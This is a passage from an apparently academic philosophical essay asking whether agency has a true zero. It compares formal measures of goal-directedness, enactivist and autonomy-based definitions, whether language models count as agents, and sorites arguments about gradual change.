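Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity compares a system with a perfect seeker rather than a random one. They plot the length of the system's path against its starting distance from the goal and take Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line. If starting a centimetre further away adds a centimetre to the path, Q is 1, and if it adds four centimetres, Q is 0.25. Q approaches zero only as the slope grows without limit, so no system with a finite slope has a Q of zero.

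Lee and McShea apply their measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they decline to set a cut-off. The marble in oil illustrates why setting one would be difficult, since it does not score zero on either reading of gravity's role. If gravity guides the marble to its goal, as in McShea's field theory, the marble's persistence is 1. If gravity is instead a background condition to correct for, every available move leads downwards, so R is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

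### What a goal adds to a prediction

In MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the baseline is again chance, but the comparison is between predictions. They start from Dennett's intentional stance. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. For every level of success at getting the cheese, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. They then find which of these models best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely. For one decision, the score is

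MEG = max E[log p(D) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is what the mouse does, p(D) is its probability under the model, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

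The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues gives a score of zero to anything that cannot affect whether the goal comes about. This seems right for a stone, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that if the goal is cheese and the maze has none, every possible behaviour scores zero, which is also the highest score available. A hungry mouse searching every corner then gets the same score as a "cheese-craving stone" that can't move. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may show only a lack of evidence.

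In one of their experiments, a simulated agent crossed a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The agent did as well as possible every time, but its score for that target fell as the target grew, because it became easier to succeed by accident.

High scores can also be misleading. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the highest possible score when its goals are measured over its own actions, because one can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it does. A clock, for example, would have the goal of moving its hands as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, but someone has to choose those variables.

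Later work has tried to separate wanting a goal from being able to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, designed for language models, which first measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities on a task. This could help with the stone, since a stone can do very little. But a system with no relevant abilities would have none to use, so it isn't obvious that its score should be zero rather than undefined.

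### Agent or device

An earlier approach replaced chance with a rival explanation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule connecting what the system meets with what it does, and an agent description is a goal that the system pursues more or less well. If the two are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

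where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description won by about 940 to one. After 100 random steps, the probability that it was an agent was 0.08.

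That figure is a probability, so a low value doesn't mean a small amount of agency, just as an 8 per cent chance of rain doesn't mean light rain. The natural dividing point is 0.5, where the agent and device descriptions do equally well. Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is close to this point, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path.

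The verdict also depends on which agent descriptions the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For this same path, the odds favoured the agent descriptions by about 700 trillion to one when they allowed a change of goal, but favoured the device descriptions by about a trillion to one when each agent had to keep a single goal.

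The table compares the four measures for three simple kinds of behaviour, in a space where half of all random moves lead towards the goal.

| Measure | Moves at random | Goes straight to the goal | Always moves away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search efficiency (K) | 0 | Above 0 | Minus infinity |
| Persistence (P) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| MEG, for one left-or-right choice | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Probability of being an agent | 0.08 in one test | Above 0.99 in one test | Depends on the goals considered |

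The measures disagree most in the last column. An animal that always runs from a predator's smell is pursuing a goal, and MEG reflects this, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a minus sign. Lee and McShea say that negative values of persistence would count as randomness, which doesn't describe an animal that flees every time.

### A necessary condition inside the system

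All these measures rely on what a system does. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems can perform equally well by very different internal means. On their view, we can't distinguish an agent from a good imitation by performance. Imitation is the more serious problem, because a few thousand hands would show who plays poker better, but watching an imitation for longer may not reveal that it is one.

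Kagan and colleagues therefore classify systems by how they process information. In Class I, the output is just the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise. A Class II system transforms its input in a more complicated way and may have a memory, but the transformation T stays the same. In Class III, the transformation itself changes in response to what the system has done:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

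T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here I is the input, R the output, ε the noise, and G the rule for changing T. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not sufficient. A necessary condition of this kind could establish a true zero, because a system that fails it has no agency. A system with a low behavioural score may have agency but have had no chance to show it.

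*E. coli* would probably pass, because its receptors change their sensitivity in response to their own activity, and the Class III device that Kagan and colleagues simulate imitates such receptors. AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that chooses Go moves, would fail once training ends, because it then turns positions into moves in a fixed way. Yet Orseau and colleagues give it as an example of a purely reactive system that we can describe far more simply by its goal of winning than by its mechanism.

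The thermostat also fails, but Kagan and colleagues list one on-off thermostat in Class I and another in Class II. The Class I thermostat they simulate is a switch that turns on and off on a schedule regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything.

The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on what we count as the system's internal state. If we include the changing transformation T, G becomes a fixed rule for updating that state, and the Class III system becomes a Class II system with a larger memory. Kagan and colleagues put the ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past voltage, in Class II because its governing law stays the same while its state changes. But the equations governing their Class III device also stay the same.

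Rajcic and Søgaard found it hard to identify a neural network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the weights do not encode goals directly, but the failure of two kinds of classifier is limited evidence for that.

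*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) identifies agency with a lasting gap between how a system organises itself and how an observer's model describes it. For a rolling stone, the paper enters this gap as "N/A" rather than zero, because the stone has no internal organisation of the right kind to compare with the model. Mass offers a similar contrast, since a photon has zero mass, while the number seven isn't the kind of thing that can have a mass. If agency doesn't apply to stones, they are off the scale rather than at the bottom of it.

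### Giving a rock a goal

Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues defend that idea in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They argue that checking any of these requires first making a choice that the system doesn't dictate.

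In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can draw the boundary so that the stick is part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule for responding has to change.

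Goals are the most important case. Abel and colleagues say we can give a rock the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. We can likewise give a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees the goal of 20 degrees. More generally, any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives zero to every outcome. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple or useful goals, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

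But these goals are not equally good. The zero reward function fits every behaviour because it makes all actions equally desirable. It therefore predicts nothing, and its MEG score is zero. The rock cannot fail to convince people that it is a rock, just as the ball cannot fail to follow a path of stationary action. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. They also acknowledge they have no formal proof of their claim. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them is not entirely arbitrary.

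Speed depends on the frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train has a speed of zero relative to the seat and perhaps 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. A photon's mass is zero in every frame. Levin compared a true zero of agency to the photon's mass, but if Abel and colleagues are right, agency is more like speed. A system could still have no agency in a stronger sense if it scored zero in every frame that helps anyone predict or control it. Their argument that frames disagree about nearly all systems doesn't rule this out, because it covers every frame one might adopt, not only the useful ones.

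### Whether chance is the right baseline

Absolute zero was convincing partly because extrapolations from different gases gave the same temperature. The measures of agency don't agree in this way. Several give a random mover zero, but the marble's K is 0 or 1 depending on how we describe the slope.

Chance is a sensible baseline for showing that success was not luck, but moving at random is different from having no agency. A tourist who explores a city by tossing a coin at every corner is still an agent. Hardly anyone thinks a marble in a bowl is an agent, even though its movement isn't random.

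Levin's own test suggests physics as the baseline, so that the score measures how much talk of goals adds to what physics predicts. The marble would then score about zero, as it should. But people might score zero too, because an observer who could calculate the behaviour of every particle in a human body might not need to mention the person's goals.

Orseau and colleagues encounter a formal version of this problem. If computing time is ignored, any agent description can be turned into a device description that is longer by only a limited amount, by adding a program that works out what the goal requires. They suggest giving less weight to descriptions that take longer to compute. People would then be far above zero, because calculating someone's day from physics would take impractically long, while the marble would stay near zero. But how heavily to penalize computing time depends on the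 observer's resources, so this zero is principled only once we specify the observer. Zero decibels likewise has a definite meaning that refers to human hearing.

### More than one zero

So far, this section has treated agency as a single quantity. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues instead that a system has a profile of agency with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning. Lee and McShea think that goal-directedness alone has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. They imagine two people with the same goal. The more persistent one always has it in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags, so almost every move is in the right direction but the path is very long. The more plastic one mostly drifts but occasionally makes rapid progress.

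Each dimension could have its own zero. A simple thermostat corrects the temperature but makes no plans, so it might be above zero for goal-directedness and at zero for planning. With several dimensions, there may also be no single ranking of systems by agency. A chess program may plan further ahead than a bacterium but be less autonomous, in which case neither has more agency overall. Still, a system at zero on every dimension would rank below all the others, so there could be an overall zero without a single scale.

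If a system scores zero on only some dimensions, whether its agency is zero depends on how we combine the scores. Suppose a thermostat scores 0.5 for compensation and 0 for indeterminacy. Adding the scores gives 0.5, but multiplying them gives zero. Levin's "and" works like multiplication if both conditions are necessary. An electron that pursues no goal then also scores zero, however undetermined its behaviour is.

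## Stricter conditions: self-maintenance, norms and whole-organism control

A thermostat with a speck of radioactive material to delay its switching meets both of Levin's conditions, so it scores above zero whether we add the scores or multiply them. Many biologists and philosophers would still deny that it is an agent, though they disagree about what is missing. Some say it has nothing at stake in the room's temperature. Others require an agent to act as a whole, or to have a model of the effects of its actions.

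### An individual, a source and a norm

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make the most detailed proposal of the first kind in *Defining Agency* (2009). They belong to the enactivist tradition, which holds that mind and agency arise from how living things maintain themselves. They compared definitions from robotics, biology and philosophy and found a common core, that a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They drew three conditions from this core.

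The individuality condition requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. We can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our interest in them makes them one thing. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent cannot get its boundary from an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. If they are right, Abel and colleagues cannot make every boundary depend on a choice of frame. The argument is not decisive, because two people could each draw the other's boundary, which gives a circle instead of an endless series.

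Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of the interaction. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, but only the diver acts. Spending energy is not the difference, since a bird gliding on the wind also acts. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

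dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they interact. The equations for S and E treat agent and environment alike, but the equation for Δp breaks this symmetry because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions in Q for a limited time T. For example, when a diver pushes off from a rock, free fall replaces contact with the rock.

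The normativity condition requires the system to regulate the interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it is not an action because it serves no goal. A planet does not meet the condition either, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, just as a ball cannot fail to follow a path of stationary action.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the three conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. They also describe a kind of organisation that would meet them all. An agent, on this account, is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going, and its norms are then whatever it needs to continue.

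### A thermostat, a candle flame and a bacterium

A thermostat does well on the asymmetry condition, because its switch changes how much heat flows into the room. But its sensor, switch and wires do not produce or repair one another. The owner chose the setting of 20 degrees, and the thermostat will last just as long if the room stays at 15.

A candle flame seems to meet the individuality condition as defined, because each of its processes would stop without the others. The heat of burning melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour feeds the burning, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. The flame also has something like a norm, since it must stay hot enough to vaporise wax. But it doesn't regulate these processes. If a draught cools the flame, it can't shelter itself or seek more fuel. The air it draws in helps keep it alight, but that flow is one of the processes that make up the flame,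 not an adjustment to them.

In a bacterium, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of metabolism together. Swimming towards sugar brings in fuel for both. The table adds two cases from *Defining Agency*, one in which a body acts without a norm and one in which it benefits without acting.

| System | Marks itself off as an individual | Source of the interaction | Norm of its own |
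|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Candle flame | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the bacterium counts as an agent depends on how its swimming works. Barandiaran and colleagues specify chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, and add in a footnote that the regulation can't come from a subsystem with a fixed norm of its own. But the receptor pathway in *E. coli* looks very much like such a subsystem, and it draws the cell towards some substances that do little for its growth. On a strict reading, *E. coli* meets the definition only to the extent that its metabolism alters how the pathway responds, as Potter and Mitchell say it does. On a looser reading, it is enough that swimming towards food usually helps the cell survive,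 but then the norm plays no part in producing the behaviour.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the definition to a system with no metabolism, a simple simulated robot. Its controller records how sensor readings and motor outputs change together, and tends to repeat what it did before in a similar state. The records fade unless the robot passes through the same states again, so a pattern of movement survives only by recurring, much like a habit. Egbert argues that some structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them last. Egbert compares this adaptation with chemotaxis that depends on metabolism and chemotaxis that does not.

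If Egbert is right, an agent need not be alive. But the candidate for agency here is the robot's pattern of movement, not the robot itself, which suggests the definition may be too broad. A nail-biting habit also persists through repetition, and it may move to a finger if someone bandages the thumb, but few people would call the habit an agent in its own right.

### Parts that maintain the whole

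The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio give a more detailed account of self-maintenance, which Fulda summarises in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. Its central idea is "closure of constraints". A constraint affects a process without being used up by it, as when an enzyme speeds up a reaction or a membrane keeps chemicals from drifting apart. Over time both wear out, and the cell has to replace them with the help of other constraints, such as the ribosomes that make its proteins. A set of constraints has closure when its members depend on one another for their upkeep and together maintain the whole system they depend on.

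A candle's wick is also a constraint, but the flame burns the wick and cannot rebuild it. In autonomy theory, closure makes a system what it is, and agency is the system's capacity to interact with its surroundings in ways that preserve that closure.

Autonomy theory offers an answer to Bedau, who argued that the marble's movements lack a benefit and that no purely causal condition could supply one. On this theory, a heart ought to pump because pumping sustains the body that sustains the heart. The benefit is the system's continued existence, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's interests. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces this kind of organisation from the simplest protocells to human beings, and argues that goals replace equilibria in agents. A critic could still ask why continued existence should count as a benefit for a bacterium but not for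 a flame.

### From goal-directedness to anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, distinguish four properties that other accounts often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up while exchanging matter with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if it tends to maintain what keeps it viable. It is an agent only if its own organisation also anticipates possible futures and selectively changes how it deals with its environment in light of them. An open-ended system can also rebuild the norms and means of action that define its future possibilities. The four properties are not successive stages of evolution, and a system can be goal-directed without being an agent.

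They argue for anticipation from the fact that the parts of a cell wear out at different speeds. Suppose an enzyme lasts ten hours and takes one hour to replace. The cell must start making the new one before the old one fails, so its organisation prepares for something that has not happened yet. This is anticipation only in a thin sense, since a cell that made the enzyme at a constant rate would have the replacement ready in time without forecasting anything. The preparation would count towards agency only if it also changed how the cell behaved towards its surroundings.

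López-Díaz and Gershenson object that definitions based on goal-directedness cover too many systems. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, they write, but the norms that govern this behaviour have different origins. They also apply this criticism to the 2009 definition, which seems unfair because that definition already requires the system to generate its own norms.

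### Modelling the consequences of action

*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives anticipation a more exact meaning. It starts from the measure of surprise in Friston's free energy principle. If a system's model assigns probability p to an observation, the surprise is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Variational free energy is an upper limit on surprise, and many self-organising systems can be described as reducing their free energy from moment to moment.

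Some systems can also reduce expected free energy, which concerns observations they have not yet made. This requires a model of what would follow from each available action, including those the system doesn't take. Beni and Friston reserve a human-like sense of agency for systems with such models, which they call temporally "thick". On their account, a goal is an intended future state that may not come about. "You and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot," they write, and they say evolution cannot either. They present this as a supplement to Levin's account of goal-directedness, which they find too uniform across scales.

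Beni and Friston's condition and the enactivists' can give opposite results, so the first is not simply a stricter version of the second. A heating system might have to bring a room from 10 degrees to 20 by six o'clock when it can warm the room by 4 degrees an hour. It predicts that starting at four would leave the room at 18 degrees and that starting at three would waste fuel, so it starts at half past three. It compares the consequences of several actions, but it does nothing to maintain itself and its owner chose the goal. *E. coli* maintains itself but compares only two stretches of its past. The heating system is therefore closer to meeting Beni and Friston's condition, while the bacterium is closer to meeting the enactivists'.

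Beni and Friston can accept this, since they want to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness and say they don't regard the simpler kinds as counterfeit. But then a bacterium that fails to meet their condition lacks one sophisticated kind of agency and may still have a simpler kind.

### Action by the whole organism

Philosophers of action have usually started from human intentions, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler agents. Tyler Burge starts from simpler organisms in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where he describes a "primitive agency" that paramecia and amoebae can have. It requires no representations, meaning inner states such as beliefs or intentions that stand for things in the world.

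On Burge's account, which Pollon (2019) sets out in *Agency in the Natural World*, primitive action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities" and not just from its subsystems. A paramecium acts when it turns its body so that its mouth opening faces the food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane, because that process doesn't engage the whole organism. Burge also excludes some useful whole-body behaviour, such as shivering and most sneezes, because it does not come from the central capacities.

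In animals with a central nervous system, we can roughly identify these capacities with what that system controls. A paramecium has no nervous system, and Burge does not say what takes its place. Pollon considers the cell nucleus as one candidate, but bacteria have no nucleus. He argues that on any straightforward biological reading, Burge's account counts all behaviour as action, and that if we adjust it to fit Burge's examples, it again requires representations. Burge could reply that he offers examples and a rough guide, and that later science will find what the examples have in common. Pollon answers that no discovery could then count against the account, which makes it trivial.

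Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He takes the basic form of agency to be movement towards the place that best meets an organism's several needs overall, when those needs may compete. His examples are the water flea *Daphnia* and the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*. His criterion excludes trees because they cannot move to another place, however well they regulate their leaves.

Even if Burge can't define central capacities, his examples raise a difficulty for the enactivists. Barandiaran and colleagues cite pumping ions across a cell's membrane as one of the simplest ways an organism regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. On Burge's view, pumping ions would presumably be no more an action than letting proteins through. If it is an action, almost every living cell acts all the time, including the cells of a person who is asleep.

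### Language models

Whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, count as agents depends on the conditions chosen. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) concede that such models could easily count as agents if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described them as having agency without intelligence. But Barandiaran and Almendros think this view is too liberal, because not every output of a system is an action, and they apply the three conditions from 2009 instead.

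A language model fails the individuality condition, they argue, because people build and maintain it, and its own activity does not produce it. It is also unclear what the individual would be. Candidates include the text, the trained network that transforms it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The model fails the normativity condition because engineers choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and because a wrong answer poses no threat to the model.

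Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about interactional asymmetry. The model responds to a prompt, but it also feeds its own output back into itself, and engineers can add memory, planning and tools, all of which make it more of a source of what happens. They conclude that the model is a "library-that-talks" rather than an agent.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is now out of date. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but models that reason at length now often correct themselves partway through an answer. Language-model agents can also carry out much longer tasks than they could when the paper was written. Neither change refutes their main argument, which is about where the standard of success comes from, not how well the model meets it.

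Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, reject that requirement for the kind of agency that interests them. A system has what they call functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. It needs autonomy in how it pursues the objective, but not in choosing the objective. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify because it cannot adapt. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Language models have some functional agency, since they adjust to earlier parts of a conversation. Humans have more, because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

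In a language model, the text so far shapes what comes next. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the model has no internal state, while Miehling and colleagues call it "stateful", but both are describing this mechanism. The system has a memory only if that text counts as part of the system rather than part of the environment. *Position* (2025) describes a related "identity crisis" in agents built around language models, and calls for scientific tests of whether they meet the criteria for agency.

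A soldier who carries out an order is pursuing a goal that came from someone else, so an imported goal does not rule out agency. An enactivist would answer that the soldier has other concerns, such as staying alive, that make the order matter to the soldier, and that a language model has none. This difference is real, but whether pursuing a goal requires such concerns is a separate question. Not everyone who accepts the enactivist verdict thinks it settles what a language model is. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) agrees that these models lack autonomy but rejects the description of them as "just another tool".

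### Whether an agent has to maintain itself

The three conditions don't mention life, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that living organisation is sufficient but not necessary for agency, so an artificial agent is possible in principle. For example, a program might earn money by writing and use it to rent the computers it runs on. It would stop running if it stopped earning, so it would have to deal with its customers in ways that keep it going. An enactivist might object that the program's files, unlike a cell's enzymes, don't degrade when they are separated, since someone could restart the program from a disk years later. But laboratories also revive bacteria that have been frozen for years.

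Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the enactivist approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. A company fits the conditions fairly well. The staff make the goods, sales of the goods pay the staff, and either would soon stop without the other. Short-lived groups fit badly. If four strangers lift a car off a cyclist and then part, they have acted together towards a goal, but the group did nothing to maintain itself. A campaign that plans to disband once a law has changed also fits badly, because achieving its goal would end it.

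Individual organisms raise the same problem. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting does not help to maintain the bee. Treating the colony as the agent does not solve this, because the bee does the stinging. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow norms that sustain habits or a psychological identity instead of a body, so they could say that a person who dies for a principle is preserving an identity. But if anything a person cares about can be part of that identity, the requirement of self-maintenance no longer excludes much.

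These cases suggest that self-maintenance is one source of goals, perhaps the earliest, but that a system can pursue a goal without it. Self-maintenance explains why food matters to a bacterium, but it does less to explain what makes the bacterium's swimming an action, since digestion also keeps the cell alive.

### Reduction or unexplained purpose

Fulda finds a deeper problem with scientific explanations of agency. A good account has to locate agency in the causal order by explaining what physically makes something an agent, without presupposing agents. It also has to show that goal-based explanations are indispensable. Fulda argues that each leading theory meets only one of these requirements.

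Autonomy theory locates agency in closure of constraints. But if those constraints fully explain what a cell does, its goals seem superfluous, as Froese and colleagues argued about the autogen. The philosopher Denis Walsh's ecological account instead identifies agency by persistence and plasticity. When a gazelle jumps left, the cheetah chasing it turns left too, and we explain the turn by saying that catching the gazelle required it. This account gives goals a role but does not explain what in the cheetah's body makes such behaviour possible. We therefore seem to have to either reduce purpose to mechanism or leave it unexplained.

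López-Díaz and Gershenson make nearly the opposite criticism of autonomy theory, that it risks treating agency as an irreducible property that life confers. Fulda's reading fits the theory better, since closure is a causal arrangement that biologists can investigate part by part. A defender of the theory could accept the reduction Fulda describes, since identifying a cell's purposes with a physical arrangement does not eliminate them.

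Fulda tries to avoid the choice with an account in two stages. In the first, we identify agents by their behaviour and explain that behaviour by their goals. Physicists similarly group fluids and magnets into one "universality class" because they behave alike near certain critical points, despite their different materials. In the second stage, we use closure of constraints to explain how a particular organism can behave that way.

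But a homing missile also turns when its target turns, so at the first stage it looks much like the cheetah. Fulda excludes the missile because its goal comes from its designers, but its movements don't show this. To exclude it, Fulda has to look inside and find that its parts do not maintain one another, which is a fact about closure. The account therefore distinguishes agents from other goal-directed systems at its causal stage, not at the stage where goals explain behaviour.

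## Whether gradual change rules out a zero

Every stricter condition leaves some systems that are hard to classify. Levin thinks such cases are hard because there is no line between agents and everything else. He argues mostly about cognition, but applies the same reasoning to agency:

1. Every animal with cognition descends from much simpler organisms through a long series of small changes.
2. Parents and children differ so little that no parent without cognition has had a child with it.
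3. Each animal also develops from a single cell, and at no moment does an embryo without preferences turn into an animal that has them.
4. For any two systems on opposite sides of a supposed line, engineers can build intermediates.
5. So there is no line.
6. So perhaps nothing has zero agency.

Levin is firm that there is no line, or at least that nobody has proposed a convincing one, but he is much more tentative about whether there is a zero.

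### Ancestors, embryos and hybrids

The evidence from ancestors and embryos goes back only as far as cells. Levin says in an interview with Thought Economics that people start life as "a little blob of chemicals", but also that development contains no step from non-living to living, because the mother, the egg and the embryo are alive throughout. A fertilised egg already regulates its own chemistry, so no stage of anyone's development resembles a rock. Heredity goes back only to the first things that reproduced. If agency began with them, every parent and child since could have had some, and everything Levin says about parents and embryos would still be true. The chemistry that led to the first cells may also have changed gradually, but that needs separate evidence.

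The argument from engineering also applies to combinations of living tissue and machines. Levin describes cultured neurons that learned to fly a simulated aircraft, and animal brains connected to robots instead of their usual bodies. He imagines a range of hybrids, from a person whose brain controls an assistive device (95 per cent human) to a robot with some human brain cells (5 per cent human). Engineers could build any mixture in between, so no percentage can mark the point where true cognition begins. He makes the same point in the Thought Economics interview, arguing that nobody would end a friendship with a neighbour because the digital share of the neighbour's brain had risen from 49 to 51 per cent.

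This is a good argument against making living material the mark of agency. But we can tell little about how a system is organised from its percentage of living cells. Two robots could each be 5 per cent brain cells, with one using the cells to steer and the other carrying them in a sealed jar. Both ends of Levin's range may also be agents, since a robot with no living cells can look for a lamp and find it. If they are, the range need not include a point of zero agency.

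A more relevant series would end with a lump of granite. Suppose an engineer replaces the lamp-seeking robot's parts with granite, one at a time. The robot might gradually get worse at finding the lamp, and it could be hard to say which replacement ended its search. But the granite at the end would not be looking for the lamp at all.

### Heaps and bald heads

Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides is thought to have devised the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a collection that is not a heap into a heap. It follows, absurdly, that a million grains do not make a heap.

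The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must form a series along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end but not at the other. The percentage of living cells fails the first condition, as the robot with the jar shows. The third condition matters even more here, because a sorites series for "agent" must include something that is not an agent.

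The reasoning also works in reverse. If a small change never makes the difference between an agent and a non-agent, we can start with a person and conclude that an electron is an agent, but we can also assume that an electron is not an agent and conclude that no person is one. Levin would reject the conclusion about people, so he cannot rely on the principle that leads to it.

Most philosophers who work on vagueness think that the principle fails somewhere. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so some exact number of grains makes a heap and one fewer does not. If they are right about "cognition", some parent without it did have a child with it, though we could never find out which. Supervaluationists hold instead that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. Each meaning has a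 cut-off, but they don't all share one, so it isn't true of any particular parent that it was the last without cognition. It is still true that one grain is not a heap, because one grain is not a heap on any acceptable precise meaning of "heap".

A blurred boundary can have clear cases on both sides. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as someone clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo as someone clearly not, with borderline cases between them. No exact number of hairs separates the two groups, but it does not follow that everyone has some hair.

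We can therefore distinguish three claims about agency: that the boundary of "agent" is blurred, that the scale has no lowest point, and that everything is above zero. Other vague words show that one of these claims can be true without the others.

| What the scale measures | Word with a blurred boundary | Lowest point | Is everyone above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairs on a head | Bald | No hairs | No |
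| Height | Tall | No height | Yes |
| Wealth | Poor | None, since a debt can always be larger | No |

Levin's argument supports the claim that the boundary is blurred. But it doesn't settle whether everything has some agency, as everybody has some height, or whether some things have none, as some people have no hair. In one of his own examples, the law treats people as becoming adults at 18, although nothing so sudden happens to them. This is a good reason to think the legal line is artificial, but it doesn't show that a newborn baby is already adult to some small degree.

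Levin could answer that he is talking about the amount of agency, not the word "agent". If the amount changes only a little at each step, it can't suddenly disappear, but it can still reach zero, just as a braking car slows smoothly to a stop.

### How small steps can produce something new

Levin challenges anyone who believes that consciousness appeared in a phase transition to name the indivisible change in the body that produced it. A phase transition is a change in how matter is organised, such as water freezing. The same challenge applies to agency, but it assumes that a new kind of organisation must appear all at once.

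Iron is a counterexample. Each of its atoms is a tiny magnet. Above about 770 °C, heat keeps the atoms from lining up, and the iron has no magnetisation of its own. Below that temperature, neighbouring atoms begin to line up. In the simplest model, the magnetisation M of a small region just below the critical temperature T_c follows the rule

M ∝ √(1 − T/T_c)

with temperatures in kelvins. At T_c the formula gives zero, and M then grows smoothly as the iron cools. Strictly speaking, the zero is exact only for an infinitely large sample. Even so, the model combines a gradual beginning with a whole range of temperatures at which there is no magnetisation. Agency could have begun in the same way, without any jump for Levin's opponents to find.

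Closing a feedback loop is closer to the case of agency. The example is again the room with the open window, which loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoor air at 5 degrees. This time the heater has no on-off switch and gives 1,500 watts, plus k watts for every degree the sensor reads below 20. The room settles 1,500/(200 + k) degrees too cold, which is 7.5 degrees when there is no correction (k = 0).

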